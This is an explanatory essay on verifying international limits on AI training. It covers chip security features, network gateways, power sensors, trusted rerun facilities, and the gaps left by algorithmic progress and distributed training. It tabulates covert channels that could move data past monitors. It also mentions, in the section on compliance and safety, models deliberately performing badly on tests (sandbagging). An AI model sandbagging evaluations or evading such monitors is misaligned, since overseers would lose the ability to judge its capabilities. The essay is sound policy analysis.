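Another approach is to leave no spare capacity by having the chips fill their idle time or empty memory with pointless calculations whose results the verifier can check. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes accounting for more than 95% of a developer's computation this way. The proposal mainly targets reinforcement learning, because a developer could secretly generate the trial answers needed for this training on chips that are supposed to be serving customers.

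The same proposal calls for wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, to erase a newly trained model before the developer could finish copying it to the machines that serve customers. According to the proposal, such measures could probably provide at least a year of extra time if governments introduced them early enough, but developers could probably work around looser rules because existing prototypes for checking a model's answers tolerate too much deviation.

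In the example run, the remaining 5% is about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. As with hidden chips, this exceeds MIRI's limit but might be tolerable under a looser agreement.

### Monitors in the chips, on the network and at the power supply

Baker and colleagues describe three technical layers of verification. Each could in principle do both tasks alone, and using several would protect against the failure of one.

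| Layer | What it reveals | What both sides must trust | Existing chips | Main unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code and model ran, in the greatest detail | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Insecure ones may need replacing | Proving that a chip matches its published design; identifying disguised software |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, or in and out of the data centre | The taps and the facility that analyses the data | Most versions fit; the strongest need redesigned hardware beside the chip | Proving from the traffic that only the declared work ran |
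| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical signs of activity | The sensors, their enclosures and the facility that reruns work | Can be added | Predicting the correct reading; preventing tampering |

Some security features are already common because customers want them. One is confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot read, and issues a signed statement identifying the program. The FAR.AI talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending this to whole data centres, with security cameras and door controls that outsiders could check. A developer might then prove facts about a model's general design without revealing its weights.

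The signed statement is only as trustworthy as the chip that produced it. Chinese inspectors would have to believe that American chips had no secret way to sign a false statement, and American inspectors would have to believe the same of Chinese chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to check chips during design and manufacture, which found that none is sufficient alone against a highly capable adversary. Software also cannot repair a flaw that someone has built into the silicon.

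Network taps avoid some of this dependence because engineers can design them for verification alone. The most ambitious version, FlexHEG, puts a separate security processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. It could count operations, record hashes of the training data and confirm that the chip had not performed certain operations. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable itself by blowing tiny fuses.

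Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, to stop the results of secret work from leaving. The proposal builds on the "digital perimeter" in Harack and colleagues' report. The gateway hashes everything that passes through and sends only the hashes to the verifier, which can later ask for some of the original data to be rerun in a trusted facility.

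The design does not require either side to trust the other's electronics. Passive glass splitters give each side a copy of the light in the fibre, so the prover can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that nobody has altered them. The gateway also uses random numbers to overwrite the parts of each message where a cheat could hide a code. Neither side controls these numbers, because each side commits to a number before both reveal theirs, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway releases data on a fixed schedule so that the timing carries as little information as possible.

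Some hidden channels remain. The table gives their worst-case rates, based on Cankaya and colleagues' estimates for a data centre with 200,000 chips. The exception is the timing figure, which is for a single 100-gigabit link with no limit on how many messages the prover sends in each time slot.

| Hidden channel | Bits it could carry | Time to smuggle out one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Small differences in the model's answers | 40 million a second | Under 3 days |
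| Number of messages sent in each time slot | 1,900 a second | More than a century |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 a day | Millions of years |

The slower channels are too slow to send out a model, but they could still carry a short answer, such as the result of a secret calculation. The gateway also doesn't address secret work whose results the prover uses inside the data centre, for instance to design its next model. Taps on the cables between the chips could help with that, but they would have to process far more data.

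### A facility that both sides trust

Most of these methods need somewhere to rerun the prover's work. A mutually verified data centre, as in Harack and colleagues' plan, is built for this and can be much smaller than the data centre it checks. Because the verified data centre is a separate building, the prover does not have to replace the chips it already owns.

The computers inside the facility have access to everything the verifier must not see, including weights, data and code. So the prover worries that a hidden transmitter or corrupted chip will send its secrets to the verifier, while the verifier worries that a corrupted chip will approve a false record. Both would have to examine the building, control who enters it and agree on what may leave. Scher and Thiergart think that reaching enough confidence in the facility might take years of collaboration.

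Cankaya and colleagues suggest a way to reduce that time. If taps and splitters control everything that enters and leaves the computers rerunning the work, those computers could use the same type of chip as the original, and neither side would have to trust the chips. Each side might also bring its own machines into the sealed building. If both sets of machines produced the same result, it would be convincing, because the two governments are unlikely to have conspired. The machines would then have to stay in the building unless both sides had proof that nothing remained in their memory.

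I/O controls of this kind still leave the problem of showing that a reference example is authentic. This was already the hard part of the template method for verifying nuclear warheads, in which inspectors compare each warhead with a known example. Kimpson likens recordings of permitted AI work to that method.

### What engineers had tested by December 2026

The most detailed published tests are of power sensors. Kimpson clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of readings while the chip trained a language model, ran it, did unrelated calculations or sat idle. The model had 168 million weights, which is tiny by frontier standards. He then trained a program on recordings of only the declared activities (running the model and sitting idle) so that it would flag anything else.

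It detected all 188 episodes in which the chip switched from running the model to training it, some as short as five seconds, with a median delay of three seconds. It also flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples of training that Kimpson had disguised in other ways, for example by lowering the chip's power limit or by training in the background while the chip answered requests. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

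One false alarm is too little evidence to estimate the true rate well, but the rate would have to be very low for inspectors to monitor many chips. If each of 10,000 chips raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 1,000 an hour. They would also need to investigate correct alarms, because the program detects only that work is undeclared, and it raised alarms almost constantly during calculations unrelated to AI.

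Earlier tests took the opposite approach and taught programs to recognise training itself. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp achieved 97% accuracy from power readings on model types their program had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari achieved 98% across nine types of chip, using data from the chips' monitoring software. But when operators mixed training with other work in a way the programs had not learned to recognise, detection fell to 43% in one study and to between 48% and 88% in the other. Gargiulo and Kulp raised it to at least 98% with an additional test.

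Such programs may also work badly on someone else's equipment. When Kimpson tried two of Gargiulo and Kulp's programs on his own recordings, one missed all the background training in his hardest case. The other detected it but wrongly flagged every sample in which the model was reading a customer's request.

Kimpson's method has a different weakness. The prover might corrupt the recordings of permitted work that set the alarm threshold. In one test, he slipped 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings. The program then missed all the background training in his hardest case and raised no extra false alarms. It still caught ordinary, undisguised training, so a simple test would not have revealed the fault either. The verifier would therefore have to watch the prover make the recordings, and test the program with training that closely resembles permitted work.

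The test did not include a prover that studied the detector and adjusted its disguise, as a government would. It also did not cover clusters, in which thousands of chips work together and exchange data.

Engineers have begun to build larger systems. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME article from August, described the people working on this technology as "a small group of engineers". Amodo, a hardware engineering company that also hosted the chip Kimpson used, is building a pilot that combines network taps with reruns on a rack of H200s. The rerun method is designed to tolerate small rounding differences. Amodo is also working on power analysis and ways to wipe a chip's memory.

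Lucid Computing, a start-up, operates a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded red team tries to defeat the monitors. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Such testing matters more than another successful demonstration by a designer, because a treaty's monitors would face opponents trying to defeat them. This account of both projects comes from an article by their builders, which reports no results from either.

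| Method | Demonstrated | Still on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Power sensors | Detection of hidden training on single chips with small models | Whole clusters, large models and a prover that adapts |
| Rerunning a model's answers | Close matches despite rounding, with a measurable leak | Leak-free checks across a frontier data centre |
| Gateway on outside cables | A slow software simulation; separate devices that scrub traffic at full speed | A complete gateway |
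| Full check of a frontier training run | Nothing published | The whole process, from hashes to verdict |

Cankaya and colleagues' simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. They expect a small team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that a determined cheat could probably defeat the technical layers until research made substantial progress, and that still seems right.

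More money could speed up the work. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, urge the US government to accelerate verification technology, though they are not sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an appeal that lists Cankaya as its contact, seeks engineers, funders, diplomats and people who know the Chinese AI industry. It notes that companies could also use the technology to prove to customers that they are running the model they claim to run. That market could pay for some of the development before any treaty exists.

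### Signing before the tools are ready

Governments could still stop AI training without these tools, but with more disruption. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to run again. He describes himself as a non-expert, but his reasoning fits what engineers have demonstrated so far, because inspectors can confirm that a building has no power much more easily than they can tell what 100,000 busy chips are doing.

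Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the United States does not yet have the technology to confirm confidently that China has stopped.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* takes the opposite view. Under its plan, inspectors would work beside company staff, study digital records, question employees and examine the hardware. The article argues that hiding an unapproved training run from them would be extremely difficult. A version on LessWrong concludes that a slowdown is "already technically possible" and that only political will is missing.

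How well inspectors with free access to offices and records could detect violations depends on how small a violation they have to catch. They would have a good chance of noticing a frontier training run, which lasts for months and involves many engineers, but much less chance of noticing that 2% of the chips in a busy data centre were training something for a few minutes at a time. This access would also expose far more secrets than hashes and trusted facilities would.

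Others would rather remove the need for complicated checks. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian members of parliament that governments should stop making the chips, according to openparliament.ca. He considers this more robust than technical verification. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a less drastic version. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* explains that factories would switch to chips that run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones, for perhaps ten years. Manufacturers could also design the chips to run only approved models.

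Inspectors would then have to check the design of new chips but not everything the chips computed. The millions of chips already in data centres could still train models, so governments would have to collect them, switch them off or monitor what they compute.

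## What verified compute limits cannot guarantee

Even if inspectors counted every AI chip and confirmed that no training run exceeded the agreed limit, dangerous AI could still appear, because a model's capabilities depend on more than computation. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He considers five almost impossible to reverse: more efficient training methods, new kinds of AI, the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of AI that acts autonomously. A perfect chip count would not rule out any of these. Barnett works for MIRI, which wants a halt, but much of his list also appears in the work of people who favour looser agreements.

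### Better training methods

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years

compute needed = compute needed today / rᵗ

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP after four years. If it falls sixfold a year, the same capability would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Published estimates of this yearly factor, r, range from about 1.5 to 60, partly because they measure different things.

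The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the result as a halving every 8.4 months, or a 2.7-fold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to annual falls of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold. For more recent models, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about sixfold.

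MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. It finds that, among models from 2023 to 2025, the compute later developers needed to match an existing capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year, including gains from post-training. Estimates like this are easy to distort. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for models that match earlier ones with less compute, and warns that careless use of this method could produce an estimate of a 5¹²-fold improvement a year. A fivefold difference between two models released a month apart would be enough to produce that number.

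*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds from price data that the cost of running a model that reaches a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. This helps in estimating how many chips someone needs to use a dangerous model, but it is little help in judging a limit on training, because it doesn't measure training costs.

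Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that progress is very fast, but says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. It adds that most of the gains might come from better training data. If so, a ban on algorithm research could miss much of the progress it was meant to stop.

The lowest figure comes from experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they removed recent improvements from small language models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Ho and colleagues' method implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold at small scale, or about 1.5-fold a year at most.

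| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute | Years until a 10²⁴ FLOP capability needs only 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training of small models, 2012–2023 | At most about 1.5-fold | 11 or more |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About threefold | 4 to 5 |
| Estimate cited in *From AGI to ASI* | Recent models | About sixfold | 2.6 |
| MIRI | Matching earlier models, including post-training, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 1.1 to 1.7 |

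The last column matters because MIRI's draft treaty asks for no permission below 10²² FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues explain the gap between their figure and the higher ones by showing that some improvements help more at larger scale. They found that the transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM, the design it replaced, to reach an easy target, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that some of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas may have been a few old ideas that worked better as developers bought more chips.

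If compute stops growing, some of the efficiency gains may stop too, which is the best reason to expect a compute limit to last longer than the historical trend suggests. In an extreme model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), capabilities eventually stagnate once compute is fixed, however good the algorithms become. But according to the same paper, a long-lasting limit might lead researchers to develop methods suited to small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had only 29 million weights, so applying their results to frontier models requires a large extrapolation. Nobody has measured how fast training methods improve under a treaty.

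### Lower thresholds and a shrinking response time

Governments could respond by lowering the limits every year, which would work for a while. If the limits fell to a third of their previous level each year, the largest group of chips that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100s to about a fifth of one H100 after four years. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual chips, and eventually ordinary consumer computers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says it is doubtful that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

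A freeze on training can also become less stable if the number of chips keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. Neither advances its AI, but compute doubles every six months. The second country needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it starts cheating on the first day, but only 5.7 months if it waits two years, because it has more chips by then. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, and has to pay for more monitoring to deter cheating.

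In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These times depend on assumed payoffs and an illustrative forecast of AI progress, so they aren't predictions. The mechanism is plausible, though, and it supports giving a treaty council power to limit chip production as well as training.

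### Why research limits are the hardest to check

If lower thresholds gain only a few years, governments would also have to slow the research that makes the thresholds obsolete. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would probably be necessary for any pause longer than a few months.

The article on research in MIRI's draft would divide restricted work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and banned research. Members could not fund, teach, publish or host banned research, or help with it in another country. Each government would need an agency that stayed in touch with scientists in neighbouring fields, punished violations and received reports from anyone who made a forbidden discovery by accident. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government present. This person's presence might stop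 the foreign interviewer from intimidating the researcher, but would also make the researcher less likely to admit to working on a secret government project.

Harack and colleagues' test for verifiability shows why these rules are much harder to check than a limit on training. A large training run leaves evidence, but developing a better algorithm may take only a few people, ordinary computers and some small experiments. Inspectors would also have to establish that no such work was happening anywhere, and even a country with nothing to hide would find that difficult to prove.

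The number of people to watch depends on whom the treaty covers. The draft's estimate of 5,000 technical staff covers only the leading AI companies. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, roughly a million work for the most relevant hardware companies, and millions more have basic technical knowledge of AI. Some of these people could move to countries that do not cooperate. Barnett adds that governments unwilling to admit inspectors to military data centres may be equally unwilling to open classified research programmes. Their rivals would need reassurance even if no such programme existed.

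If AI models can do AI research, watching human researchers will be much less useful, and inspectors will have to know what the models are working on.

Research limits could slow progress even if some violations went undetected, because most researchers want to publish, keep their jobs and obey the law. The draft cites a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, after which biologists voluntarily gave up certain dangerous genetic experiments. It also cites the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Inspectors would also get some physical evidence, because a training run that used an unknown method would suggest that someone had done restricted research.

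Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes that the draft treaty would slow software progress to about 50% a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would take more than 11 years to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, compared with about four years if progress were threefold a year. This delay would be valuable, but it depends on the assumed rate, and slower progress would not protect the treaty from a sudden breakthrough.

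### Training spread over many small sites

Developers prefer to put their chips in one place because the chips constantly exchange data during training. Newer methods need less communication, so a developer can spread the work over distant sites that are each too small to attract attention. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. It says that if these methods keep improving, the physical signs of frontier training could disappear within a decade.

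Scattered training need not defeat a treaty. Harack and colleagues assume it will work almost as well as centralised training, and design their checks to cover small data centres too. Rahman finds that limiting the size of each site would not be enough alone, but that chip registers, limits on memory, whistleblowers, surprise inspections and intelligence work could together restore control. Splitting the work across sites also requires more buildings, suppliers and staff, any of which might expose the project.

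A developer might also rent computing power from several cloud companies and stay below the reporting threshold at each one. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), this would be hard to detect unless the cloud companies share information. Banks face a similar problem with customers who split a large payment into small ones. As in banking, a treaty could apply the threshold to the total work done for each customer.

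Scher and Thiergart suggest physically limiting the connections that leave a small group of chips, so that the chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The slow connections would be enough to send answers to customers but not to train a large model jointly with other groups. This restriction would require only small changes to existing equipment and no access to the owner's code. However, it would become less reliable as training methods needed less communication, which is one reason MIRI's draft bans research on such methods.

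### Models that already exist

A training limit can do little about a dangerous model that someone has already trained. According to Barnett, a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a single cluster of a few chips. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, so copies are easy to hide and deletion is hard to prove. Inspectors would then have to control which models are run as well as which are trained, even on very small clusters.

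Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it do more computation before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these methods as a source of progress that, unlike traditional approaches, doesn't depend mostly on larger training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut the computation used for each answer tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much in training. If the reverse also holds, a model trained just below 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁵ or more by using ten times as much computation per answer.

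Barnett notes that a model that only becomes dangerous with a great deal of computation may have to run on large clusters that inspectors already monitor, which would limit the danger. However, *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that many small deployments could together use as much computation as one frontier deployment without any of them being large enough to detect. It concludes that controls on the chips themselves would then be the fallback.

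MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models because, as of August 2025, they did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Barnett still proposed allowing this a year later, but it may not stay safe for long. Anthropic now waits before using new models to help build their successors, which suggests that these models already do useful research. The longer governments delay an agreement, the more uses of existing models they may have to control.

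For private models, Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a secure data centre and closely monitoring what happens there. AI companies have some experience with such monitoring because they already look for users who ask for help with biological weapons. It is unclear how well it would detect forbidden AI research, which can look much like ordinary programming. The options are worse for models with published weights. Governments could require chips that run only approved models or prepare society for attacks.

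### Weapons and other mobile devices

Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons are among the hardest to verify of the agreements that Harack and colleagues examine. They think five years of serious work would improve verification of these rules only from "very limited" to "limited".

To check a rule that an armed drone must ask a human before it fires, inspectors would need to examine the drone's software and sensors, which could also show them how to jam or deceive it. The owner could install different software as soon as the inspectors left. A country might have thousands of such drones, constantly moving, each with a small processor that no chip register covers.

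Compute limits would still cover some of the work behind military AI, because armed forces also need data centres to train large models. Governments will be reluctant to open those sites to inspectors. MIRI's draft would let inspectors visit sensitive facilities less often and rely more on automated equipment there. MIRI acknowledges that treating these facilities differently might seem unfair and weaken support for the agreement. A rival might also suspect forbidden training at the sites where access was most restricted.

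A treaty on frontier AI could sensibly leave out most weapons, because a drone with a small, specialised model is unlikely to escape human control and take over the world. But governments could then comply fully with the treaty while competing to build faster and more autonomous weapons, and a crisis involving those weapons could start a war.

### Complying with a rule and being safe

Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors might confirm that a developer used fewer than X operations to train a model, or that the model scored below Y on a test, without learning whether staying under those limits prevents the harm governments are worried about. They leave the choice of good rules to other research.

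Scher and Thiergart give the example of a rule that developers must test how much a new model would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and must reduce any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely. They say that for such a test to be useful, inspectors must test the right model, both sides must keep their secrets, and the test must measure what matters. Secure hardware can help with the first two conditions. But Scher and Thiergart say the science of evaluation is too young to meet the third for many important properties, even if engineers solve the other problems.

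A test can miss a danger because nobody thought to look for it, or because users later find a better way to use the model. The model may also deliberately perform badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. Harack and colleagues list this among the open-ended challenges of evaluation.

Simple arithmetic shows when better tests matter more than better inspections. Let v be the chance that someone breaks the rules undetected, a the chance of disaster if that happens, and b the chance of disaster if nobody does. The total chance of disaster is

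v × a + (1 − v) × b

With v at 5%, a at 50% and b at 10%, the total is 12%. Halving v, the chance of undetected cheating, reduces the total to 11%, while halving b, the danger that remains under full compliance, reduces it to about 7%. But if the rules are so strict that b is only 1%, the total is about 3.5%. Halving v then reduces it to 2.2%, while halving b reduces it to 3%.

These numbers are invented, but they help distinguish the proposals. A treaty that lets development continue if models pass their tests depends heavily on the quality of the tests. A ban depends more on detecting violations, because those who comply with it pose less danger. That reduced danger is the main safety argument for a low training limit, even though such a limit also stops many harmless models.

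### The harms that verification could do

A monitoring device that collects enough data to detect a forbidden training run may also expose model weights, customers' data or military plans. Someone who stole the weights could spread the capability that the treaty was meant to contain. The proposed safeguards include devices that both sides have examined, analysis in sealed facilities that release only a verdict, and confidential whistleblower channels that accept only narrowly defined reports. Each safeguard reduces what outsiders can learn, but most of the technical ones still need development.

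Concentrated power is harder to prevent with engineering. A government that knows where every large group of chips is and what it computes has a powerful tool against political opponents and disfavoured companies. If the monitoring equipment can also switch the chips off, control of it becomes even more valuable. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no government could shut down a data centre alone. That would protect countries from one another, but a government could still use its domestic monitoring powers against its own citizens without anyone else's approval.

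MIRI admits that authoritarian governments could abuse parts of its draft, including central control of AI infrastructure and the tracking of researchers. It argues that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might otherwise control superintelligence. As safeguards, it proposes shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency. The comparison is persuasive to readers who think a company will soon build a superintelligence it can control, but those who consider this unlikely will see definite new surveillance powers justified by a speculative danger.

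Research would suffer most under the strictest proposals. MIRI's draft protects work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling, but many of the methods that improve a medical model also improve a general one. A new training technique that makes models safer might also make them cheaper to train, and officials would have to decide whether to allow it. Long waits for permission would hurt universities and small companies most, because they cannot afford a large compliance department.

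The United States currently limits exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, which affects harmless users as well as armies. Baker and colleagues think that if exporters could verify how buyers used the chips, the government might be able to relax some of these limits and still achieve their purpose.

The simplest safeguard is to monitor only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which leaves nearly all researchers and businesses alone. Better training methods are the biggest threat to this safeguard because they steadily reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. Governments may eventually have to choose between inspecting many more people and accepting that they will miss some small but dangerous projects.
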